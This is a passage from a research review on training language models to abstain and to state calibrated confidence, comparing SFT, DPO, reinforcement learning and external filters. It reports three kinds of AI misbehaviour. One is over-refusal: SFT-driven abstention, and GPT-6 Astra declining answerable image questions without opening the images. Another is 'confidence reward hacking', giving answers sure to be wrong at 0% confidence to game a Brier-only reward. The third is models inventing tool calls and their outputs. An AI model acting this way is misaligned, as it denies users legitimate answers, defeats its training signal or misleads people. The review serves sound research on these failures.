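The truthful rate makes abstention look better than it is. With a threshold of 1.0, a question the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown, so the model receives full credit for abstaining on it. Raising the threshold labels more questions unknown, so more abstentions earn credit. This explains at least part of the rise in truthful rate at higher thresholds, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence that a high threshold makes the model more truthful.

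The measure also obscures how many right answers the model loses in training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the SFT result as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%, but 45.05% is the share of questions the model got right in all ten samples. When Zhu and colleagues tested the model on TriviaQA before this training, it got 54.0% right, and Xu and colleagues measured 58.9%. The prompts differed, but the model seems to have lost about half of its right answers with SFT, and about 15 to 20 percentage points of accuracy with DPO.

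The training labels also need to come from the model itself. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for Mistral-7B, abstentions on known questions rose from 19.2% to 27.7% of all questions, and with labels made for Baichuan2-7B they rose to 36.4%. Both datasets also had more questions labelled unknown, which would make any model more cautious, so the mismatch in knowledge is only part of the explanation.

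The larger Llama-2-70b-chat did better with its own labels. After SFT, it answered 66% of the questions and got 13% of those wrong, while the 7B model answered 35% and got 17% of those wrong.

### New questions

Cheng and colleagues also tested the trained models on two datasets not used in training. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and only 24.65% of its questions were known to the model. ALCUNA's questions are about invented entities, so the model should always abstain. The last row shows the score of a model that never answers.

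| Method | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, abstentions on unknown | Natural Questions, truthful rate | ALCUNA, abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 19.8 | 41.7 | 61.5 | 91.7 |
| SFT | 15.9 | 54.0 | 69.9 | 98.0 |
| DPO | 20.9 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 98.1 |
| Best-of-ten | 20.6 | 47.4 | 68.0 | 98.3 |
| PPO | 23.1 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 92.7 |
| Relabelling | 15.4 | 56.9 | 72.3 | 99.0 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 100 |

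The trained models kept abstaining on unfamiliar questions, and DPO again gave more right answers than SFT. But DPO's truthful rate on Natural Questions was lower than SFT's. The truthful rate favours abstaining on this dataset because the model doesn't know the answers to three quarters of the questions, and a model that always abstained would have outscored all six methods. The number of right answers is a better guide here, and it shows the same trade-off as on TriviaQA.

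ALCUNA leaves little room for improvement, since a model abstained on 92% of its questions with prompting alone. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) raised the abstention rate on 1,000 ALCUNA questions from 96.6% with SFT to 97.3%, a difference of seven questions.

### The same recipe with images

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the recipe to LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that answers questions about images. They kept only clear images so that most failures would come from missing knowledge rather than from misreading the image. With a threshold of 0.7, 60% of the 3,000 test questions counted as known.

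They compared SFT alone with SFT followed by each of three preference methods: DPO, ORPO, and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. The table gives percentages for the 7B model. In the second test, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when appropriate and included two examples.

| Method | Right, plain prompt | Abstentions on unknown, plain prompt | Truthful rate, plain prompt | Right, with instruction | Abstentions on unknown, with instruction | Truthful rate, with instruction |
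|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 12.4 | 57.9 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 63.1 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 66.5 |

DPO recovered right answers here too, but it removed most of the abstention that SFT had taught. With the plain prompt, the model abstained on 82% of unknown questions after SFT and 14% after DPO. The 13B model showed the same pattern. By contrast, DPO kept most of the abstentions in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

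Several differences could explain this. Song and colleagues had more known questions, so "I don't know" was the rejected response in 60% of their pairs. They also trained for three epochs instead of one, at twice the learning rate, and their DPO loss had no SFT term. ORPO, which includes one, kept more of the abstentions, but CPO did nearly as well.

In Song and colleagues' table, SFT's truthful rate for the 7B model with the plain prompt is 7 points higher than ORPO's, although they say ORPO's is the highest. ORPO's advantage there is that it kept the right answers SFT lost. ORPO was clearly the best method only for the 13B model with the instruction, where its truthful rate was 76.6%, compared with 69.4% before training and 67.3% after SFT.

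To look for evidence that the model had learned its own limits and not just a stock phrase, they also measured the log-probability the ORPO model assigned to "I don't know" as a response to each question. The average rose from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions, but also from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. The gap between the two grew by only 0.05, so most of the change was a general increase in the tendency to abstain.

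### Labels without an answer key

The recipe needs an answer key, which developers don't have for most of the questions users ask. Xu and colleagues replaced it with agreement among the model's own answers. Their rule ranks an answer above an abstention if more than half of the sampled responses give the same answer, and below it if fewer than half do. Their method, which they call reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, uses these pairs to train a reward model and then applies PPO, but they would also work with DPO.

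A model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong. If it wrongly answers "the Rhine" eight times out of ten, the rule produces a pair that ranks an answer above "I don't know". That answer will usually be "the Rhine", in which case training on the pair reinforces the error. The rule also picks the preferred answer at random from the sampled ones, so it may select a minority answer even when the majority is right.

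Xu and colleagues tested the quality of these pairs by training reward models on them. The test pairs came from GSM8K, and this time the team used the answer key. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct response.

| Training pairs | Questions the model always solves | Questions it never solves | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness only | 95.0% | 27.3% | 51.6% |
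| Plus GSM8K pairs labelled by agreement | 42.9% | 56.3% | 53.4% |
| Plus arithmetic pairs labelled by answer key | 91.6% | 41.6% | 57.9% |
| Plus both | 70.6% | 64.9% | 67.1% |

With the agreement pairs alone, the reward model preferred abstention on 57% of the questions the language model always solved and on 56% of those it never solved. It had learned to prefer abstention more often, but not when to abstain. Llama 2 solved only about a quarter of GSM8K problems, so its answers probably disagreed on most of them, which would mean that most of the pairs favoured abstention. The agreement pairs were useful only when combined with the arithmetic pairs.

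The final language model shows a similar difference. On arithmetic, where the labels came from a calculator, accuracy on answered questions rose from 37.8% to 72.8%. On GSM8K, it rose only from 25.0% to 29.6%, and the model lost nearly a third of its right answers. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because arithmetic problems may also be easier to sort by difficulty, since longer numbers are harder to multiply. The tradeoff was much better on TriviaQA, where the method cut wrong answers from 38.8% to 18.1% of all questions and right answers from 58.9% to 50.1%.

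### Borderline and stale labels

Even labels based on an answer key are unreliable near the threshold. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) cite lucky guesses and correct answers that fail the scoring program's format check. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then kept only the quarter of questions on which the classifier was most certain and used its predictions as labels for SFT.

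For Llama3-8B-Instruct, using the classifier's labels and discarding borderline questions raised a combined score for answering and abstaining from 74.4 with ordinary labels to 77.1 on TriviaQA, and from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions. The classifier's labels alone gave 75.7 and 62.5, so discarding the borderline questions added about 1.5 points on each dataset. These experiments did not test preference pairs, but Xu and colleagues' three-way rule has a similar effect because it leaves abstentions out of the pairs for every question the model gets right only some of the time.

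A correct label can also become wrong as the model trains. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times in ten, and the developer, using a threshold of 0.5, labels the question unknown. If training on other questions raises the model's accuracy on this one to eight in ten, the pair still teaches it to abstain. Cheng and colleagues labelled the questions with the original chat model but began DPO from a model already trained with SFT, so some labels may have been out of date before DPO started.

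Zhu and colleagues tried to measure this effect by fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions it already answered well, then testing it again on the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the 5,175 questions where it had been below 50%. On TriviaQA, where they measured the share of correct answers among ten samples, only 12% of the questions that had started below 50% improved.

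The 69% figure probably overstates how many labels become outdated. It includes any increase, however small, even if the probability did not cross the threshold. The probability rose for only 13% of the MMLU questions that started at 50% or higher. A model whose probabilities became less extreme would produce the same pattern without learning anything.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to reduce over-refusal by removing the unknown questions on which the model had improved. On MMLU, this filter alone lowered wrong answers from 21.6% to 18.4% and right answers from 63.9% to 62.1%. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 13.2% to 11.2% and right answers from 45.4% to 43.0%. The model got a smaller share of the questions it answered wrong, but it abstained more often, contrary to the filter's purpose.

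A more direct remedy is to relabel the questions between rounds of training, as in iterative DPO. For the TriviaQA training set, each round would take about 876,000 responses. Online reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels by scoring the current model's answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding fixed labels to such a reward lowered the average score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, from 25.6 to 23.2. The paper attributes the drop to the labels becoming outdated as the model changed. The labelled reward penalised every answer to a question the original model had never solved, so a model that learned the correct answer during training lost points for giving it.

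## Does abstention carry over to unanswerable questions, documents and tools?

Unlike labels based on a model's knowledge, labels for unanswerable questions stay correct as the model learns, so a developer can use the same preference pair for any model. When a question comes with documents or tools, the right response depends on what the prompt supplies and sometimes also on what the model knows, so some of these labels can go out of date.

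### General preference data

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets for AbstentionBench, covering the six scenarios listed earlier, such as false premises and missing context. Most came from existing datasets. The team made some of the rest by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so over-refusal was rare.

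A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each response counts as an abstention. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of responses, but its prompt includes the correct label for the question, which could sway its decision on ambiguous responses.

The team tested every stage of Tülu 3, the open recipe in which Huang and colleagues traced how confident errors grew. The table shows average recall on unanswerable questions and average accuracy on answerable ones.

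| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

DPO on Tülu's general preference data raised recall by 10 points at both sizes. Some of this gain may be stylistic, because the benchmark counts caveats and partial answers as abstentions. DPO can make responses longer, which leaves more room for caveats.

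On questions with underspecified contexts, the 8B model's recall dropped sharply during SFT and ended below the base model's, a clear failure that doesn't show in the averages. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions of this kind.

Tülu's training data also include examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. CoCoNot also supplies seven of the benchmark's roughly 30 test sets. None of those seven covers underspecified contexts. The model may therefore have improved mainly on the kinds of question it had seen in training.

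The last stage, reinforcement learning on maths and on following precise instructions, lowered average recall by only one or two points, which on its own is weak evidence of harm. The differences are much larger for models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Recall was 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, compared with 66% for the Llama model it started from, and 43% for s1.1, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B.

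Reinforcement learning does not have to reduce abstention if the training data include unanswerable problems. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems with missing premises. Its abstention rate on underspecified questions rose from 21.1% to 63.6%.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

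The newest models in the original AbstentionBench study date from early 2025. Tests of more recent models give mixed results and do not separate the effect of DPO from that of other training stages.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests current models as agents that answer questions about satellite images. Twelve of its questions lack the evidence for an answer, and each model attempted each one three times, for 36 runs in total. Ten models abstained in at least 30 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5.

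Some of the newest models abstained too often on answerable questions. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer in 38.8% of runs on questions that required recognising something in the images, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

Smaller open models still tend to answer when they should abstain, even if they have detected that a question is unanswerable. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models maths problems with no valid answer and told them to say "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Qwen3-14B abstained on 54% of the problems and a distilled Llama 8B on 17%. Yet by the end of the reasoning, simple classifiers using the models' internal activations could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy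 for most models.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a similar internal signal for impossible maths and code questions in models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. It was almost unrelated to the signal that makes models refuse harmful requests, so training a model to refuse such requests may do little to make it abstain on impossible questions.

If a model already detects that information is missing, training only has to teach it to act on that signal, which may take very little data. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute phone call but omits the initial rate. One copy of the model answered the problem 32 times per training step. A frozen copy was given the same text plus an instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable. Training moved the first copy's token probabilities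 towards those of the frozen copy. This is a form of self-distillation and uses no preference pairs.

The table shows the results after ten steps on 744 test questions about maths, history and science.

| Model | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions, before → after | Right answers to answerable questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% → 86.1% | 90.6% → 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% → 85.9% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

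Before training, Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified the missing information on nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. Training cut this to 4.5%. The accuracy of a classifier on the model's internal activations hardly changed, which suggests that the model had not become better at detecting missing information.

Adding the missing sentence back to the training problem removed the whole gain, so the gain depended on the information being missing. It also depended on the choice of problem. Four other unanswerable problems raised correct abstentions by the 4B model to between 80% and 83%, but two others had almost no effect.

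### When the documents do not help

Many systems search for relevant passages and add them to the prompt before the model answers. The model should then abstain only if neither its own knowledge nor the passages contain the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* turns this rule into preference pairs.

The team estimated whether the model knew the answer to each question by sampling several answers without any passages, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the retrieved passages contained or implied the answer. These two checks sorted the questions into four groups, each with its own preference pairs.

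| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Chosen response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answer caused by the passages |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers with and without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers with and without the passages; the correct answer |

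In the last row, the team marked even the correct answer as rejected because they did not want to reward lucky guesses. The drawback is that training suppresses a correct answer whenever the samples did not show that the model knew it.

The team trained three models on 10,000 pairs each. All three had already received extra training to cope with irrelevant passages, and two of them never abstained. The loss combined DPO with an SFT term and a small classifier that predicts which of the four groups a question belongs to.

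The table shows the results on 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The figures are percentages of all questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Starting model | Right | Wrong | Abstained, neither source had the answer | Abstained, at least one source had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46 → 42 | 54 → 22 | 0 → 22 | 0 → 14 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52 → 49 | 48 → 26 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 9 |
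| Llama-3-8B | 43 → 46 | 53 → 22 | 3 → 20 | 1 → 12 |

Wrong answers fell by roughly half or more in every model, while right answers changed by at most 4 points. Many of the abstentions in the last column probably replaced wrong answers, so the column likely overstates over-refusal. In the 7B model, for example, abstentions on questions with an available answer rose by 14 points while right answers fell by only 4.

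The team then removed parts of the 7B model's training one at a time. The overall score in the table is the share of all questions that the model either answered correctly or was right to abstain from.

| Training | Right, when a source had the answer | Abstained, when neither did | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.7% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| No pairs where neither source has the answer | 73.3% | 0% | 48.2% |
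| No pairs where both sources have it | 54.6% | 61.5% | 57.0% |
| No pairs where only the model has it | 53.4% | 77.7% | 61.7% |
| No pairs where only the passages have it | 58.5% | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| No wrong answers among rejected responses | 68.5% | 38.5% | 58.2% |
| No DPO term | 38.8% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| No SFT term | 54.6% | 3.5% | 37.1% |

The preference pairs for questions that neither source can answer matter most, because without them "I don't know" appears only as a rejected response and the model never abstains. The other pairs mostly limit over-refusal. For example, without the pairs in which only the model has the answer, it abstains more often and gives fewer right answers. The training data also needs to include the model's own wrong answers as rejected responses. Leaving them out cut correct abstentions from 65.0% to 38.5%.

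As in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on trivia, the model abstains too much when trained without the DPO loss term and hardly at all without the SFT term.

Labels based only on the model's own knowledge, as in the trivia recipe, work badly here because they train the model to abstain even when the answer is in the passages. Trained on these labels, the 7B model answered only 32.6% of the answerable questions correctly, and its overall score was 45.8%, slightly lower than before training.

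The training and test questions came from the same three datasets, so the experiment does not show whether the model would also abstain when reading other kinds of document, such as contracts or medical records.

### When the tool is missing

An agent can also lack a tool it needs. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with one particular tool, such as a request for the current time in a named town. In one test the model had no tools, and in another it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Each test had 296 requests, and a language model judged whether the responses invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

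The team started from ReCall-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to reason and use tools through reinforcement learning. They then built two kinds of preference pair:

- **Tool missing.** The chosen response admits that the model cannot call the required tool. The rejected response invents the tool and its output.
- **Tool available.** The chosen response calls the tool correctly. The rejected response declines to help.

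The second kind is meant to stop the model from declining everything. The table compares DPO on these pairs with an instruction not to use tools that the prompt does not provide.

| Model | Invented calls, no tools | Invented or misused calls, irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
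| ReCall-7B with DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reduced false tool calls far more than the instruction did, but the model still made them in most cases. DPO reversed a little over 60% of the increase that reinforcement learning had caused, and also erased about half of the gain on ordinary tasks.

If false-call rates changed linearly with task score between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ReCall-7B, a model with the DPO model's task score would make false calls in about 64% and 78% of cases. The DPO model's actual rates, 55.8% and 71.4%, are only modestly lower, so much of its improvement could come from partly undoing the earlier training.

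Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing false tool calls unavoidably worsens task performance. Their evidence is weak, because they report only one DPO model and do not vary the balance between the two kinds of preference pair. The task score also doesn't show whether the model declined to use available tools or used them badly.

Newer models do much better when they have no tools, but they still often make false calls when given irrelevant ones. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B invented calls in 4.1% of cases when it had no tools and made false calls in 36.2% of cases when given an irrelevant tool. With reasoning on, the rates rose to 5.4% and 56.8%.

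### Recognising a question or knowing a fact

DPO raised the 8B Tülu 3 model's recall on unanswerable questions by 10 points. This seems hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' finding that Tülu 3's confident factual errors more than doubled at the same stage.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) suggests that the growth in overconfidence is common. Moon tested the SFT, preference-trained and final versions of four open models, including Tülu 3 and the newer OLMo 3. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points from the SFT stage to the preference stage, while accuracy barely changed.

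The two effects are compatible because the tests require different abilities. Many unanswerable questions have a flaw visible in the text. For example, anyone who knows what a leopard is can see the problem with asking how fast winged leopards fly. But a question about a chemist's birthplace looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer, so the model has to judge its own memory.

A model can therefore learn to recognise kinds of question without learning which facts it lacks. Preference pairs about false premises and missing details train it to abstain when a question has those flaws, but they don't teach it which birthplaces it remembers. Meanwhile, the DPO loss can raise its confidence in the answers it gives.

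Moon's main experiment shows that a model's abstention rate can have little to do with its judgement of what it knows. Moon told the models to answer factual questions only if their probability of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt included the probability that their answer was correct.

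Li and Gu likewise expect their method to fail on subtle factual errors that the model does not detect. They also found that training longer on their single problem gradually made the model wrongly abstain more often on difficult science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can look like missing information in the question.

Training a model to recognise its own limits may not carry over evenly to flawed questions either. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen3 model to abstain on maths problems it could not solve. On AbstentionBench, telling the model to be more or less cautious had different effects on different datasets. They point out that the benchmark counts an abstention as a mistake if the question has an answer, even if it is too hard for the model.

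The two skills are only partly separate. Becker and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B made more supported factual claims and declined more requests after DPO than after SFT. Preference training can thus improve factual reliability in some recipes, though a higher refusal rate does not show that the model declined the right requests.

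## How do preference methods compare with the alternatives?

Developers can also improve calibration and abstention with SFT, reinforcement learning, a filter outside the model, or a prompt that states the penalty for errors. Few studies compare these methods directly with DPO, and their scores can be misleading when the models answer different shares of the questions.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

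A score for abstention has to set how much worse an error is than no answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, do this with a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − t points, an error loses t points, and an abstention earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, an answer earns on average

$$p(1-t)-(1-p)\,t=p-t$$

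so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. Dividing all the points by 1 − t gives the earlier rule, in which a right answer earns one point and an error loses t/(1 − t).

The average score over a whole test is the accuracy on answered questions minus t, multiplied by the coverage. The ten-question model from the first section, which gave five right answers, one wrong answer and four abstentions, scores 0.6 × (0.833 − 0.75) = 0.05 at t = 0.75. At t = 0.9 it scores −0.04, so it would score higher by abstaining on every question.

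A single score can't show which of two models is better at choosing when to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair test therefore compares models at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they answer. This is easy with a confidence filter, because the evaluator can adjust its threshold until it answers as many questions as the model it is being compared with.

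At equal coverage, a method can lower selective risk only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing each response with what the original model would have answered. If $r_0$ is the original model's error rate over all questions and c is the coverage, the selective risk is

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-A-\frac{1-c}{c}\,D$$

A is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of correct answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

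Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right. A filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of which are wrong, leaving 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. A trained model also abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which the original got wrong. On the other 70, it corrects seven of the original's errors and makes two new ones, leaving 11 errors, a risk of 15.7%. The trained model is more reliable, but it is no better than the filter at deciding when to abstain.

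### Supervised fine-tuning

*Know When You're Wrong* compares SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same questions with each method. The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The seven tests cover classification, school maths and trivia. For classification, confidence is the probability of the chosen label. For the other tasks, it is the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether its own answer is correct.

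| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly better than GRPO and DPO at calibration, and it did not reduce accuracy. The paper's figures only partly support its other conclusion, that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Both methods lowered the ECE, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy, and GRPO left the AUROC unchanged. DPO lowered the AUROC, but the whole drop comes from the maths problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Without them, the average AUROC is 0.81 both before and after DPO.

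SFT's lead is consistent with the difference between the two losses described earlier. Suppose "Yes" is the right verdict on 60% of a group of answers that the model can't tell apart, and the reference model gives both verdicts equal probability. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%, while the DPO loss, with the β of 0.05 used here, is lowest at 99.97%.

The preference pairs also put DPO at a disadvantage in this comparison. For classification and the Yes/No verdicts, the rejected response was a random wrong label. For maths and trivia answers, it was an empty string, which the model would almost never write. These pairs carry no information about the mistakes the model actually makes, whereas most of the abstention recipes use the model's own wrong answers.

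Better calibration made a confidence threshold more useful. In one test, the model looked up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence was below the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model's lookup rate rose only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. The SFT model's rate rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model gained 95% of the accuracy that looking up documents for every question would have added, with 58% of the lookups.

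These results concern SFT on correct answers and verdicts. SFT on "I don't know" responses has done worse, causing heavy over-refusal in Cheng and colleagues' trivia experiment.

### Rewarding abstention directly

TruthRL, the reinforcement learning method of Wei and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average of its group. If the model samples two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −3/8, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average is 3/8, so the abstention becomes less likely.

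Training generally encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. This amounts to labelling each question as known or unknown with a threshold of 0.5, and relabelling it throughout training using the current model's responses.

Wei and colleagues also trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO and with four further rounds of iterative DPO. They trained on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages, and tested the models on CRAG and three other datasets. The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged from the published scores. R-Tuning is SFT with "I don't know" as the target for questions the model can't answer correctly.

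| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 59 |
| SFT on correct answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 | 59 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | 55 |
| DPO | 41.0 | 51.1 | 7.9 | 55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 42 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 16.4 | 51 |
| GRPO, abstentions count as wrong | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 48 |
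| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 30 |

Fresh preference pairs helped DPO a great deal up to the third round, but the fourth round undid much of the gain. TruthRL gave as many right answers as the third-round DPO model and 13 points fewer wrong ones. This is a real advantage even though TruthRL answered fewer questions, because the DPO model could match it only by withholding those wrong answers without losing any right ones.

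However, Wei and colleagues used a much looser standard for what the model knows when they built the DPO pairs. They sampled 256 responses to each question and counted it as unknown only if all were wrong. A question the model answered correctly once in 256 attempts therefore produced a pair that ranked a right answer above a wrong one, with no abstention. Under the score they report, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.5. Pairs built with that threshold would probably have taught the model to abstain more often. Some of the gap between DPO and TruthRL may come from this choice of labels.

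TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning, depended heavily on its grader. In the main experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether answers were correct. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A plausible reason is that a strict rule rejects many correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, which makes abstaining safer. Bad grading would also damage preference pairs, but a developer can inspect those before training.

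TruthRL's abstention behaviour transferred better to a new task than that of R-Tuning, a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) method. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used in training, R-Tuning abstained on 91% of problems and solved 2%. TruthRL abstained on 3% and solved 85%, slightly more than the original model's 83%.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also train the confidence a model states next to its answer. In one widely used scheme, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model that states confidence c earns

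$$1-(1-c)^2\ \text{ if right},\qquad -c^2\ \text{ if wrong}$$

which is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains from stating its confidence accurately and also from being right more often.

This reward follows from the threshold score above. Imagine that the model takes the same test at every threshold from 0 to 1 and answers whenever t is below its stated confidence c. Added up over the thresholds, a right answer earns

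$$\int_0^c(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac12\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr]$$

and a wrong one earns −c²/2, exactly half the RLCR reward in each case. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a general version in which some thresholds count for more than others.

They also show that such a reward can become harmful without the point for correctness, which leaves only the negative Brier score. A model with a 60% chance of being right then earns −0.24 on average if it gives its best answer and states 60% confidence. It can earn 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen in training on real datasets. Rewards based only on the Brier score or the logarithmic loss have the same flaw, including those used by two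 earlier methods, SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt.

DPO is less prone to this problem when the two responses in each pair give the same answer with different confidence values, because changing a right answer into a wrong one does not lower the loss.

Even a sound reward can lower accuracy when one training signal has to improve both accuracy and calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) confirmed that ordinary GRPO increases overconfidence. As Qwen3-8B trained on maths, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. RLCR and a similar method reduced the overconfidence, but both ended with lower accuracy than GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients. When an overconfident model's better responses are also its more confident ones, the update that raises accuracy also raises confidence,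 but calibration requires lowering it.

Their method rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness. It separately rewards the confidence tokens for how close the stated number is to the result, using both the individual response and the success rate of its group. On five maths benchmarks, this cut the ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and raised accuracy by 11.8 points, matching GRPO and exceeding RLCR by 4.3 points. Tan and colleagues object that the reward, based on an absolute difference, does not guarantee that stating honest confidence maximises the reward. None of these comparisons includes DPO.

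### Filters outside the model

Zhang and colleagues compared confidence filters with three methods that train the model to abstain. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

The risk split was first used to find out where TruthRL's advantage comes from. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. The figure was only 59.5% for a filter based on average token probability, but 84.6% for one based on semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of several sampled answers vary. So the semantic entropy filter was as good as TruthRL at choosing what to withhold, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better.

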